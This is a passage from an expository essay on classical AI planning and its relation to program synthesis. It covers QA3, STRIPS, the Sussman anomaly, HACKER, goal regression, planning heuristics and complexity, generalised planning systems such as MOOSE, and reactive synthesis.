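- Any other list consists of its first element followed by the rest.
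- If two lists are equal, one can replace the other in a statement about having the same elements.

From these, QA3 derived the following program:

sort(x) = if x is not empty, then merge(first(x), sort(rest(x))); otherwise the empty list

Given the list (3 1 2), the program sets 3 aside, sorts (1 2) the same way and merges 3 into the result. Halfway through the 26-line proof, the answer literal already contains the program's conditional and recursive call, but the number to be merged is still a variable. QA3 fills in first(x) nine lines later, when it has to show that the output has the same elements as the input.

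So QA3 derived how to combine merge, the recursive call and the two cases. People had already decided to build the program around merge and had specified which smaller list QA3 could treat as sorted. Those two decisions are most of what it takes to invent this sorting method. Green acknowledges this when he lists, among problems for future research, how a program could divide a task into parts and specify each part itself.

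The proof QA3 found is also limited to the empty list and the step from a shorter list to a longer one. Showing that the program sorts every list takes a further argument by induction, which the proof does not include.

### One plan for every tower

Richard Waldinger and R. C. T. Lee wrote another program-writing theorem prover, PROW. Its axioms describe only the problem. After the prover has shown that a solution exists, a separate part of the system translates the proof into a programming language. Waldinger continued this line of work with Zohar Manna. Their *Knowledge and Reasoning in Program Synthesis* (1975) sketches a more ambitious system and works through its examples by hand. It deals particularly with tests, loops, and instructions that change the state of the machine, much as a robot's actions change the state of the world.

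*How to Clear a Block* (1987) applies methods from program synthesis to planning. Its logic, plan theory, treats plans as objects and, like Green's second notation, separates a plan from the state in which an agent carries it out. Plan theory can therefore express the planning counterpart of Green's program-writing question.

The example is a robot that has to clear a block x, which may have any number of blocks stacked on top of it. The rules of the blocks world are the same as before. No fixed sequence of moves works for every tower, because taller towers need more moves. The theorem to prove is that for every state and every block x, there is a plan that leaves x clear.

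The proof goes by induction on the number of blocks above x. If there are none, x is already clear and the empty plan works. Otherwise, some block y is directly on x. There is one block fewer above y than above x, so by the inductive hypothesis there is a plan that clears y. Once y is clear, the robot can put it on the table. This suggests a recursive plan:

clear(x) = if nothing is on x, do nothing; otherwise, clear(y), where y is the block on x, and then put y on the table

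The plan works, but the proof has a gap. Putting y on the table clears x only if y is still on x at that point. The inductive hypothesis guarantees only a plan that leaves y clear. It doesn't restrict the plan's other effects, which could include moving y off x.

Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and a robot has to clear A. It first needs a plan that clears B. One such plan is to put C on the table, put B on the table and then stack C on A. This leaves B clear, so it satisfies the hypothesis. But the next step, putting B on the table, achieves nothing because B is already there, and A still has C on top of it. Nobody would choose this plan, but a proof has to work for every plan its hypothesis allows.

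The remedy is to prove a stronger theorem than the problem asks for. One that works is that for every state and every block x, there is a plan that clears x *and moves only blocks that were above x*. This also strengthens the inductive hypothesis. The plan for y now moves only blocks that were above y, so y stays on x until the robot puts it on the table, which leaves x clear. The blocks that have moved are y and those that were above it, all of which were above x, so the stronger theorem holds for x too. If x is clear from the start, the empty plan satisfies the theorem because it moves nothing.

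The added condition is needed because the plan uses itself as a step, and relying on that step requires knowing what it leaves unchanged as well as what it achieves. Someone who only wants x clear would have no other reason to include the condition. Manna and Waldinger report that inductive proofs need challenging generalisations of this kind even for the simplest planning problems. Resolution does not help find them, because it draws consequences from the statements it has, and the stronger theorem does not follow from the weaker one. A person or some additional method has to propose the stronger theorem.

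### What the proofs cost

QA3 took one minute and fourteen seconds to find the monkey's three-step plan. Green blamed most of this on the computer, a shared machine on which a single LISP function call took about 1.5 milliseconds. He expected a newer computer to speed QA3 up, but he also listed limits that had more to do with the method. QA3 couldn't write long or complex programs, and too many possibly relevant facts overwhelmed it.

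Resolution determines how to combine two statements but not which two to combine, and trying every pair usually produces an unmanageable number of irrelevant statements. QA3 therefore started from the denial of the theorem and preferred short statements. For the sorting program, Green also had QA3 postpone statements whose answers were the empty list or repeated one function many times. Even so, QA3 tried 2,403 combinations, of which 552 worked, and generated 286 statements to find its 26-line proof. The frame problem makes proofs in planning even longer.

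The user may also learn little from a failed search. If a statement follows from the axioms, resolution will find a proof given enough time and memory. But no procedure can recognise every statement that doesn't follow, so the search may go on for ever. When QA3 ran out of time, it reported that it had found no proof, and the user couldn't tell whether the goal was unreachable or a longer search would have found a plan.

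How quickly QA3 found a proof depended heavily on how people wrote the axioms. Green describes several attempts at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Many sets of axioms for it produced no solution. With a good set of 13, QA3 easily solved the puzzle for three discs, which takes seven moves. It generated 98 statements and kept 25, discarding the rest as redundant. The proof used 13 of the statements it kept.

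Green compares the prover to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, with logic as its programming language. He warns that users who know nothing about its search strategy may write axioms that are correct but make the search hopelessly slow. Finding axioms that led to a solution was therefore also a kind of programming, and QA3's users had to do it themselves.

With four discs, the puzzle can be much harder for the prover. Green suggests having QA3 solve the three-disc puzzle first and save the result. The four-disc plan is then short: move the top three discs aside, move the largest, and put the three back on top of it. He adds that one could call this cheating, because a person told the machine which subproblem to solve first. He also notes that, with an induction axiom, his axioms imply a recursive program for any number of discs, but he had not run that version on QA3.

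## How a planner searches, and why goals interfere with each other

Green's shortcut for the four-disc Tower of Hanoi needs a person to choose the subproblem that the machine solves first. *Means-ends analysis* is a search method in which the program finds subproblems itself. Means-ends analysis is only one way of doing means-end reasoning, despite the similar names. A program that tried every sequence of actions in turn would also be doing means-end reasoning.

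### Reducing a difference

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon introduced means-ends analysis in the late 1950s with their General Problem Solver (GPS). The program compares the current state with the goal and finds a difference between them. It then picks an operator that would reduce the difference. If the operator's preconditions hold, the program applies it to its model of the world and compares again. Otherwise, the preconditions become a subgoal, and the program looks for an operator that would help achieve it.

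Tate (1975), in *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver*, works through a small example of the method. A robot with an empty hand is at place B, a ball is at place A, and the goal is for the robot to hold the ball. The robot can pick up an object only if it is at the same place as the object, and it can move only if its hand is empty.

| State | Goals, with the current one first | Does the current goal hold? |
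|---|---|---|
| Start | Hold the ball | No. Picking up the ball would achieve it. |
| Start | Robot and ball at the same place; hold the ball | No. The ball is at A, so going to A would achieve it. |
| Start | Empty hand; robot and ball at the same place; hold the ball | Yes, so the robot can go to A. |
| After going to A | Robot and ball at the same place; hold the ball | Yes, so the robot can pick up the ball. |
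| After picking up the ball | Hold the ball | Yes, and no other goal remains. |

The robot and the ball would also be at the same place if the ball were at B, but no operator could get it there. Means-ends analysis still involves search because several operators may reduce the same difference, and some of them do not lead to the goal.

Means-ends analysis saves work by ignoring most of what the agent could do. *Forward search* starts from the current state and tries the actions possible there. If the robot can go to any point on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, it has about a million possible first actions. Means-ends analysis considers only actions that would help, and only one of the million takes the robot to A. Tate points out that this advantage disappears if a great many actions would help.

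GPS's users had to supply a table of which operators reduce which differences. In STRIPS, the add lists already contain this information, since an operator is relevant if it adds a missing fact. Raphael says his group wanted a new planner because QA3 had become extremely inefficient on all but the most trivial robot problems, mainly due to the frame problem. STRIPS instead finds its actions by means-ends analysis. It keeps its goals in a list like the middle column above and works only on the first one.

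Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, uses the example of getting a cup of coffee to show how STRIPS can waste effort. Suppose STRIPS can plan either to make coffee or to buy it ready-made, and tries making it first. That requires beans, which require money, which requires a trip to the bank. STRIPS plans all of this before it turns to the next precondition, a grinder, and finds that no shop sells one. It then has to *backtrack* (return to an earlier choice and try the alternative), so the planning for the beans is wasted.

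ABSTRIPS, the descendant of STRIPS, avoids this by ranking preconditions. A person provides a rough ranking, and the program moves a precondition up if no action can change it or if it finds no short plan for achieving it. In the coffee example, the existence of a shop gets the highest rank, 5. Having a grinder gets 4, having beans, boiling water or money gets 2, and being in a particular place gets 1. ABSTRIPS first plans using only the preconditions at level 5 and assumes that the rest hold. It then adds the lower levels one at a time. It gives up on making coffee at level 4, before planning any trips.

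### Two goals that interfere

When a goal has several parts, a planner that uses means-ends analysis works on one part at a time. The simplest policy is to assume that the parts are independent, so the planner can achieve them in any order. Planning researchers call this the *linear assumption*. Cohen defends it as a sensible starting point. Six actions have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a planner with no information about the right order may as well pick one and fix whatever goes wrong.

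The standard example of what can go wrong is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after Gerald Sussman of MIT. Block C is on A, and B is alone on the table. The goal is On(A,B) and On(B,C), a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom. Whichever part the planner finishes first, it has to undo it:

| | On(A,B) first | On(B,C) first |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve this part | Unstack(C,A), PutDown(C), Pickup(A), Stack(A,B) | Pickup(B), Stack(B,C) |
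| Achieve the other part | Unstack(A,B), PutDown(A), Pickup(B), Stack(B,C) | Unstack(B,C), PutDown(B), Unstack(C,A), PutDown(C), Pickup(A), Stack(A,B) |
| No longer true | On(A,B) | On(B,C) |
| Repair the damage | Pickup(A), Stack(A,B) | Unstack(A,B), PutDown(A), Pickup(B), Stack(B,C), Pickup(A), Stack(A,B) |
| Total steps | 10 | 14 |

Once A is on B, the arm can't move B until it takes A off. If it puts B on C straight away, A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three.

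The shortest plan has six steps. *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes from Cardiff, lists them as Unstack(C,A), PutDown(C), Pickup(B), Stack(B,C), Pickup(A), Stack(A,B). The first two steps clear A, which is necessary only for On(A,B). The next two achieve On(B,C), and the last two finish On(A,B). So the steps for On(B,C) have to come between the steps for On(A,B).

The first four steps also answer the earlier exam question, which explicitly required C to be on the table. In the anomaly, a planner working only on On(B,C) has no reason to put C there.

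STRIPS can't find the six-step plan. According to Tate, it can reverse the order of two goals if it fails to achieve them in the order given, but it can't achieve a precondition of one goal before the other goal and leave the rest of the first goal until later. It also works only on the goal at the front of its list, so it doesn't detect that it has undone an earlier goal until it checks the whole goal again, and then it repairs the damage. In Tate's version of the problem, one action clears a block completely and another moves a clear block, so STRIPS returns a five-step plan when three steps would be enough.

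The ten-step plan is longer than necessary but still correct by the earlier definition. In other problems, the planner can't repair the damage. Suppose a computer has to swap the values of two registers, each of which holds one value. Copying the second value into the first register achieves half of the goal but erases the first value. Starting with the other half erases the second value instead.

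Donald Michie's Keys and Boxes problem has a similar trap. A robot has to take something red out of a room, and it can leave only if there is a key at the door. Everything at the door is red, and at least one of two boxes contains only keys, but the robot doesn't know which. When it picks things up, it gets an unknown selection of the objects at its location. If it starts by taking keys to the door, they get mixed up with the red objects, and it can no longer be sure of picking up a red one. It should first carry something red to a table, then bring objects from both boxes to the door, and then go back to the table for the red object. Tate argues that a planner like STRIPS couldn't find any solution.

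### Goal interference as a bug

Sussman (1973) approached such failures as a programmer would. *Progress Report* describes HACKER, a program that writes and debugs programs for a robot hand in the blocks world. Sussman agrees with those who advertised the early programming language FORTRAN as an automatic programmer, since it freed its users from specifying every detail of implementation, but he wanted HACKER to do more. He observes that a human programmer gets a problem to solve rather than an algorithm to write down, and usually starts with an existing program that almost fits.

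HACKER starts with a primitive action that moves one block onto another and a short program that uses it. A comment in the program lists what the action needs, including a clear top on the block to be moved. If the task is to put A on B while C is on A, the primitive returns an error. HACKER finds the comment and adds code to achieve the missing condition. It has no procedure for clearing a block, so it uses the definition of "clear" to write one that puts each block on top of the given block somewhere else. To move those blocks, the new procedure calls the original program, which now clears a block before moving it. The procedure is therefore recursive and can clear a block under a tower of any height, although HACKER fixed only one case. It closely resembles the plan that Manna and Waldinger later derived by induction, but HACKER's version has no proof.

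HACKER's first program for a tower of A on B on C achieves On(A,B) and then On(B,C). It also *protects* On(A,B), so this condition must stay true until the tower is finished. The second step violates this protection because it has to take A off B to clear B. HACKER finds that any way of clearing B would do the same, so it swaps the two steps. Sussman calls the resulting program correct, and it does work if all three blocks start on the table. But if C starts on A, the program puts B on C and then can't clear A without violating its new protection of On(B,C).

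This is the same anomaly, and swapping the steps again would only bring back the first bug. Tate reports that HACKER, after finding a violation in both orders, allows one of the violations and produces the same long plan as STRIPS.

At the time of *Progress Report*, Sussman had designed the debugging of the tower program but hadn't coded it. His thesis from later that year, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), presents HACKER as a system that improves with practice. HACKER stores its procedures in an "Answer Library", indexed by the type of problem they solve, and writes a new one if none applies.

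Goldstein and Miller (1976), in *Structured Planning and Debugging*, call mistakes that result from reasonable planning heuristics "rational" bugs. The linear assumption causes bugs of this kind. It is a reasonable heuristic because it saves a lot of search when it is true, and the planner often can't tell in advance whether it is. They designed a planner to record its decisions so that a separate debugging program could trace a bug to the decision that caused it, but had not implemented either program.

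Tate's planner, INTERPLAN, also begins with the linear assumption. It tracks how long each goal or subgoal has to remain true. When an action makes one of them false too early, INTERPLAN uses the clash to work out a new order, which may move a subgoal ahead of a goal that it doesn't serve. For the anomaly, it needs to clear A, put B on C, and then put A on B.

### Passing a goal backwards

In *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1975), Richard Waldinger proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve a second goal as well. The new actions may go anywhere in the existing plan. To find a suitable place for them, his method passes the second goal backwards through the plan and determines what must be true before each action for that goal to be true at the end.

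This calculation is called *goal regression*. For a set of facts G and an action α with the lists defined earlier, the condition that must hold before α is:

R(G, α) = (G \ A(α)) ∪ P(α), provided that D(α) contains no fact in G

The planner removes from the goal G the facts that the action adds, since they needn't hold before it, and puts in the action's preconditions. If the action deletes a fact in G, G can't be true immediately after it, whatever held before.

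Take the goal of the anomaly, {On(A,B), On(B,C)}, and suppose the last action is Stack(A,B). It adds On(A,B), which we can therefore remove. It requires Clear(B) and Holding(A), which we put in. It deletes only those two facts, and neither is in the goal. The result is {On(B,C), Clear(B), Holding(A)}. Repeating the calculation gives the whole plan in reverse:

| Action | What must hold before it |
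|---|---|
| (the goal itself) | On(A,B), On(B,C) |
| Stack(A,B) | On(B,C), Clear(B), Holding(A) |
| Pickup(A) | On(B,C), Clear(A), Clear(B), OnTable(A), ArmEmpty |
| Stack(B,C) | Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C), OnTable(A), Holding(B) |
| Pickup(B) | Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C), OnTable(A), OnTable(B), ArmEmpty |
| PutDown(C) | Clear(A), Clear(B), OnTable(A), OnTable(B), Holding(C) |
| Unstack(C,A) | On(C,A), Clear(B), Clear(C), OnTable(A), OnTable(B), ArmEmpty |

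Clear(C) drops out of the set at PutDown(C) because that action's add list includes it. The last row contains exactly the six facts of the starting state, so the plan is complete. The calculation avoids the problem that STRIPS has because both parts of the goal are in the set from the beginning.

The planner still has to choose the right action for each row. If it tries Stack(B,C) as the last action, it gets {On(A,B), Clear(C), Holding(B)}. The arm would have to hold B while A is on top of it, which can't happen if the arm lifts only clear blocks. The formula doesn't rule this out, so the planner has to detect the conflict through further search or a separate check.

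Waldinger's method applies regression to an existing plan. In the notation used here, the plan for On(A,B) alone is Unstack(C,A), PutDown(C), Pickup(A), Stack(A,B). Achieving On(B,C) after these steps would require taking A off B. But Pickup(A) and Stack(A,B) don't affect whether B is on C, so On(B,C) will hold at the end if it holds before them. The arm can't move B just before Stack(A,B) because it is holding A. Before Pickup(A), the arm is empty and B and C are both clear, so inserting Pickup(B) and Stack(B,C) there gives the six-step plan.

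Waldinger used the same method to write programs, including one that swaps the values of two variables and one that sorts three. For the swap, let x start with the value a and y with the value b, so the goal is x = b and y = a. The assignment x := y copies y into x and achieves x = b. To achieve y = a as well, the program has to end by copying a into y from some variable v. No variable holds a after x := y, so we pass the condition v = a backwards over that assignment. The assignment changes only x, so a spare variable t will do if it holds a beforehand. At that point x still holds a, so t := x gives t the right value. The resulting program is t := x, then x := y, then y := t.

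Tate complains that earlier systems could swap the values of two registers only if someone had built in advice to use a third, or if they searched far more possibilities. Here the need for a third register follows from the calculation.

For an assignment, regression replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. Regressing the condition x = b over x := y gives y = b. Tony Hoare had made the same substitution an axiom in his 1969 method for proving programs correct. Planning closely matches programming in this respect, because stacking a block and assigning a value are both steps with known effects, and the same backward calculation works for both.

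Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, maintains that people generally plan by goal regression too. Conventional planners propose combining separately made plans only after checking that the plans don't interfere. Pollock argues that an agent in a complicated world can't always do this, because there may be no procedure guaranteed to determine whether one step threatens another. The agent should instead propose the combined plan provisionally, and withdraw or repair it if it discovers a conflict.

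A planner can also avoid unnecessary conflicts by leaving the order of the steps open for as long as possible, as NOAH, a planner from the same period as INTERPLAN, does. In Cohen's example, NOAH has to go to the coffee shop and get money, and it initially leaves the order undecided. When it fills in the details, it finds that getting money means being at the bank, which conflicts with being at the shop, so it puts the bank first. If no conflict appears, the order can stay open until the agent acts. In Pollock's example, a plan for baking bread includes turning on the oven and fetching the flour, and someone who happens to be standing next to the oven can turn it on first.

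### Estimating the distance to the goal

A planner with several possible next steps also needs a way to decide which to try first. Since the late 1990s, many planners have returned to forward search, guided by a *heuristic*, here a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal. The planner examines the most promising states first. A person or a language model can write a heuristic for one kind of problem, but a planner can also calculate an estimate from the action descriptions alone.

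One widely used method is to ignore the delete lists, so facts never become false and nothing the agent does can undo an earlier achievement. The estimate is the length of the shortest plan for this simplified problem. It is never too high as long as preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, because extra facts then can't make a precondition or goal fail, and any plan for the real problem also works in the simplified one.

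In the starting state of the anomaly, the estimate is 5. Unstack(C,A) makes A clear. The arm is now holding C, but since ArmEmpty hasn't been deleted, the arm can immediately do Pickup(A) and Stack(A,B). B stays clear even with A on top, so Pickup(B) and Stack(B,C) achieve the goal. The real plan has six steps, because the arm also has to put C down.

An estimate that is off by one seems good, but it can still point the wrong way. The arm has two possible first actions:

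| First action | Estimated steps remaining | Actual steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack(C,A) | 5 | 5 |
| Pickup(B) | 4 | 7 |

A planner that always follows the lowest estimate picks up B and stacks it on C. The estimate remains 4, although the goal is now eight steps away. The only possible next action is to lift B off again, so the planner goes back and tries Unstack(C,A), which makes the detour short in this problem. The simplification ignores the interference between the two goals that makes Pickup(B) a mistake. A planner can instead add the number of steps already taken to the estimate and always examine the state with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the first plan this method selects is as short as possible.

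Finding the *shortest* plan for the simplified problem can take a very long time, but finding some plan is easy because no action ever needs repeating. Many planners therefore use the length of whatever plan they find. This is faster, but the length may be an overestimate, so they can no longer guarantee a shortest plan for the original problem.

### How hard planning can be

No known heuristic makes every planning problem easy, and there is good reason to think none could. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. "Propositional" means the problem has a fixed, finite list of facts and actions, such as the 16 facts and 18 actions of the three-block world. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, with no limit on time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem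 is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently.

A plan can be extremely long even when the problem description is short. With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs takes more than a million moves.

In Bylander's proof, a planning problem is a kind of program. The facts record the contents of a simple computer's memory, each action carries out one of its instructions, and the goal is for the computer to finish with the answer "yes". A plan exists if and only if the computer would give that answer. So a planner that was fast on every problem could quickly predict the result of any computation that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, however many steps it takes. Most computer scientists believe this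 is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

There are only finitely many states, so a planner that examines them all will still eventually find a plan or establish that there isn't one, whereas QA3 could search for ever. The result concerns the worst cases among all the problems that can be written in this form, and doesn't imply that a typical problem is hard. The problems people actually want to solve may have a structure that makes them much easier.

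In the blocks world, a program can find a plan by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which never takes more than two moves per block. But Gupta and Nau (1992) prove in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

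Gupta and Nau show that the difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks and, surprisingly, not from the kind of interference that made the blocks world famous. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A can't move onto D until C has left it, and C can't move onto B until A has left it, so one of them has to go on the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, the planner has to work out the fewest blocks it can move aside to break them all. Without deadlocks, it can easily find the shortest plan by moving each block to its final position as soon as the blocks that belong underneath are in place. The Sussman anomaly has no deadlocks, so this strategy solves it by moving C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

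## How far a plan is a program

Wooldridge gives no argument for calling planning automatic programming, but the examples so far suggest one:

1. A plan, like a program, consists of primitive operations.
2. A starting state and a goal specify what a plan must do, as a specification does for a program.
3. A world model defines what each action does, as the definition of a programming language does for each instruction.
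4. So finding a plan is synthesising a program.

Waldinger's method fits this argument well because the same backward calculation worked for stacking blocks and for swapping the values of two variables. Other cases fit less well, and each of the three premises needs some revision.

### One starting state or many

The six-step plan for the Sussman anomaly works for one arrangement of three blocks. If C starts on B instead of A, the arm can't carry out the first step. The plan has no tests to handle a different start and no loops to handle a taller tower. It is like a sorting program that works only on the list (3 1 2), which nobody would accept. The conditional plans that QA3 derived from proofs each cover a few cases, but not an unlimited number.

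*Generalised planning* looks for one plan that solves every problem in a class. *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2023) represents such a plan as a *planning program*, a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can perform an action, jump to another line if some condition is false, or end the program. While the program runs, the computer keeps track of the state of the world and the current line. The program solves a problem if it ends in a state that meets the goal. It fails if it reaches an action whose preconditions don't hold, ends in the wrong state, or never ends. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues rule out the first failure by letting such an action do nothing.

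An ordinary plan with "end" added is a planning program, so by this definition every plan is a program, though often a very simple one.

The actions in a planning program refer to blocks through *pointers*, variables that each pick out one item in the list of blocks. The actions can't name particular blocks because the next problem may have different ones. The program below clears a block x in the blocks world of the earlier sections. The arm starts empty, and the pointers i and j both start at the first block in the list.

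| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unstack(i, j) |
| 1 | PutDown(i) |
| 2 | Move i and j to the next pair of blocks, or back to the first pair after the last |
| 3 | If x is not clear, go to line 0 |
| 4 | End |

Line 2 is short for several pointer instructions. Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and x is A. With the blocks listed as A, B, C, the program first tries to unstack A from A, then A from B, and so on. Nothing happens until the eighth pair, when the arm takes C off B and puts it on the table. At the thirteenth pair, it takes B off A and puts it down, and the program ends because A is now clear.

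The program works for a tower of any height. As long as x is not clear, some clear block stands above it, and each pass through the list reaches the pair of that block and the one beneath it. Every pass therefore puts at least one more block on the table, and no instruction takes a block off the table. But the program is wasteful, since a single pass with 100 blocks covers 10,000 pairs. It may also take apart towers unrelated to x, unlike the recursive plan derived earlier by induction.

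In the example, the arm carries out four actions: Unstack(C,B), PutDown(C), Unstack(B,A), PutDown(B). An ordinary planner would give the same plan for clearing A and leaving the arm empty. This plan is more like a record of one run of the program than the program itself. Similarly, any plan for a single starting state is a program without tests or loops, but it may also be the output of a more useful program.

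Generalised planning also changes the specification. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues compare each starting state and its goal to an example input and its required output. Finding a program that fits several such pairs is *programming by example*, an established branch of program synthesis. This supports the premise that a starting state and a goal are a specification, but one pair is a very weak one. Even ten pairs don't specify what the program should do with an eleventh input, whereas Green's relation R covered every input.

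### Finding a program by search

Segovia-Aguas and colleagues search for planning programs with an algorithm they call Best-First Generalized Planning. It starts with a program of blank lines and runs it on all the training problems. Each run stops when it reaches a blank line. The algorithm then makes a copy of the program for every instruction that could go on that line, and runs each copy on all the problems. If a copy solves them all, the search is over. If a copy fails on any of them, the algorithm discards it, since filling in later lines can't change a run that has already failed. It keeps the rest and continues with the most promising. One way to rank them is to add up the squared differences between the values reached when the runs stop and the values the goals require, and prefer the lowest total. If every value is either true or false, the total is the number of goal facts that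 are still false.

Their hardest test was sorting a list of numbers. The system had ten random lists of 2 to 11 numbers, an action that swaps two numbers, and instructions for moving and comparing pointers. People set the program length at eleven lines, including the final "end", and allowed two pointers. Each of the other ten lines can hold one of at most 48 instructions, so there are up to 48¹⁰, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁶, possible programs. With the measure just described, the search took about 45 minutes and expanded 1.5 million partial programs to find a program that sorted all ten lists.

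QA3 could write a sorting program only after people had supplied the merge function and specified which smaller list it could treat as sorted. The search by Segovia-Aguas and colleagues needed neither, but it didn't prove that its program was correct. They tested the program on 100 longer lists of up to 111 numbers, and it sorted them all. They describe it as short but hard to interpret. Another of their programs reverses a list correctly, but its number of steps grows with the square of the list's length. Swapping numbers from the two ends inwards would take only one pass.

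The algorithm that found a sorting program also found one for a more typical planning task, in which a robot carries balls from one room to another. It found this program in ten seconds from problems with 2 to 11 balls, and the program then worked with up to 1,011. In this framework, the two tasks differ only in what their actions change.

### Finding rules by goal regression

In *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) extract general rules from plans for small problems. In their example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, a cake is in the backyard, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. The shortest plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go back and put it down.

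Their system, MOOSE, passes the goal backwards through this plan by the calculation described in the previous section. Before the last action, the robot must be in the kitchen and holding the cake. Before the action preceding it, the robot must be in the backyard and holding the cake. The dog's location never appears, because no action in the plan depends on it. MOOSE then replaces the names with variables, which gives one rule for each step (here X is an object and L and M are places):

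| Steps to the goal | If this holds | and the goal is | then do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot at L, holding X | X at L | Put X down |
| 2 | Robot at M, holding X | X at L | Go to L, put X down |
| 3 | Robot and X at M, hand free | X at L | Pick up X, go to L, put X down |
| 4 | Robot at L, X at M, hand free | X at L | Go to M, pick up X, go to L, put X down |

To solve a new problem, MOOSE repeatedly applies a rule that fits the current state and a part of the goal not yet achieved, preferring rules with fewer steps. The rules and this loop form a program that can deliver any number of objects. But each rule covers only situations like the one it came from. In the training problem, the robot started in the room where the cake had to go, so the fourth rule applies only if the robot starts at the destination. If it starts in a third room, MOOSE needs a rule from another training problem.

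Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE on eight kinds of problem, including transporting packages, running a lift and mixing cocktails, with 90 test problems of each kind. It solved an average of 719.6 of the 720 problems over five training runs. LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner, solved 558 with the same limit of 30 minutes per problem. On four kinds of problem that involve numbers, MOOSE solved all 360 and the best of the other planners solved 262. Some test problems were far larger than the training problems. In one domain, MOOSE learned from problems with three to five balls and was tested on problems with up to 48,500 balls.

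The comparison favours MOOSE in some respects. MOOSE had up to twelve hours to learn each kind of problem beforehand, whereas LAMA started afresh every time. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that are easy to solve but hard to solve in the fewest steps, and they removed route-finding from two of them. MOOSE found better plans than LAMA in five of the eight domains, but worse ones in the other three.

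MOOSE relies on a version of the linear assumption. It finds the shortest plan for one goal fact at a time, in random order. Chen and colleagues prove that some finite set of training problems is enough for MOOSE to solve every problem of a class if this procedure always works, in any order, and the plan for a single fact never exceeds some fixed length. To see how often the procedure works, they applied it to standard problems from planning competitions. Of 1,184 results, 590 were correct plans. None of the 35 results in the blocks world, which is not among MOOSE's eight test domains, were correct, as the Sussman anomaly would suggest.

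Clearing a block x is difficult for a different reason. The goal is a single fact, so it has no parts that could interfere with each other, but the number of steps has no limit. With k blocks above x, the arm needs 2k − 1 actions to clear it. A MOOSE rule contains a fixed list of actions, so a rule learned from a tower with three blocks above x doesn't fit one with fifty. The loop in the five-line program above suits this task because it repeats the work on one goal fact, while MOOSE repeats only the choice of a rule. Chen and colleagues leave to future work relations such as "above", which can chain together any number of On facts.

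### An environment that also acts

Planning programs start from a complete state and stop at a goal. Many useful programs never stop, and have to respond to things they don't control. A lift controller, for example, may run for years while people press buttons whenever they like. *Reactive synthesis* constructs such programs from specifications that concern whole histories. The usual specification language is *temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A lift's specification might be that whenever someone presses a button on a floor, the lift eventually stops there. The program must satisfy the specification whatever inputs the environment supplies.

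Because the child may knock over the arm's tower, no program can guarantee that the tower always stands, or even that it will stand again. The child may strike every time the arm is about to place the last block. A specification that the arm can satisfy has to include an assumption about the child. For example, if the child keeps giving the arm enough undisturbed time to finish the tower, the arm must keep finishing it.

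Green's question for program writing, whether every input x has a correct output y, is too weak for reactive programs. Suppose a program must output, at each step, the input it will receive at the next step. Every sequence of inputs has a correct sequence of outputs, but no program can produce it without knowing the future. A reactive program's output can depend only on what has happened so far, so the program is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each history.

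In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to build this restriction into the problem. If the variables have finitely many possible values, their algorithm constructs a program whenever one exists. But its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Increasing n from 5 to 6 raises that number from about four billion to about eighteen billion billion. No algorithm can avoid such growth in the worst case, because the problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. It is therefore provably harder than deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan.

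Planning falls between the two when actions have several possible outcomes and the agent can always observe which one occurred. According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of planning is complete for the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Other researchers have proved it equivalent to one form of generalised planning.

Planning and program synthesis are hard to tell apart here. The lift's controller is both a program and a plan for satisfying the building's users. Researchers have solved generalised planning problems by translating them into reactive synthesis problems. The premise about specifications therefore holds for planning in general, but an ordinary planner handles only the easiest case, in which there is one known starting state and nothing but the agent acts.

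### Exact instructions and approximate actions

The definition of a programming language determines exactly what the assignment x := y does, so if x ends up with some other value, the computer is faulty. But if a robot pushes a box and the box stops five centimetres from the predicted place, the error is in the description of the push.

Green accepts this when he has the robot look again after each push. He gives every condition in a plan two versions, a theoretical one predicted from the axioms and a real one that the robot's sensors can check to within some margin. The robot checks the real version after each step and continues if it holds. Otherwise, the sensor readings become the starting state of a new problem.

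The robot's next step depends on what went wrong. If it has run into an obstacle that was missing from its model, it can add the obstacle before planning again. Instead of making an entirely new plan, it may be able to return to an intermediate state of the old one and continue from there. After an inaccurate push, the robot has learned only where the object is now, and its description of pushing is as inaccurate as before. Green suggests using the same description repeatedly to get closer to the target and writes that "Hopefully, the process converges."

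Whether the robot ever stops pushing depends on the kind of error in its pushes. Suppose a push never misses by more than a tenth of the distance pushed. A box two metres from its target is then within 20 centimetres after one push, within 2 centimetres after two, and within 2 millimetres after three. But if even the shortest push can miss by 3 centimetres, and the box has to be within 1 centimetre of its target, the robot may keep pushing for ever.

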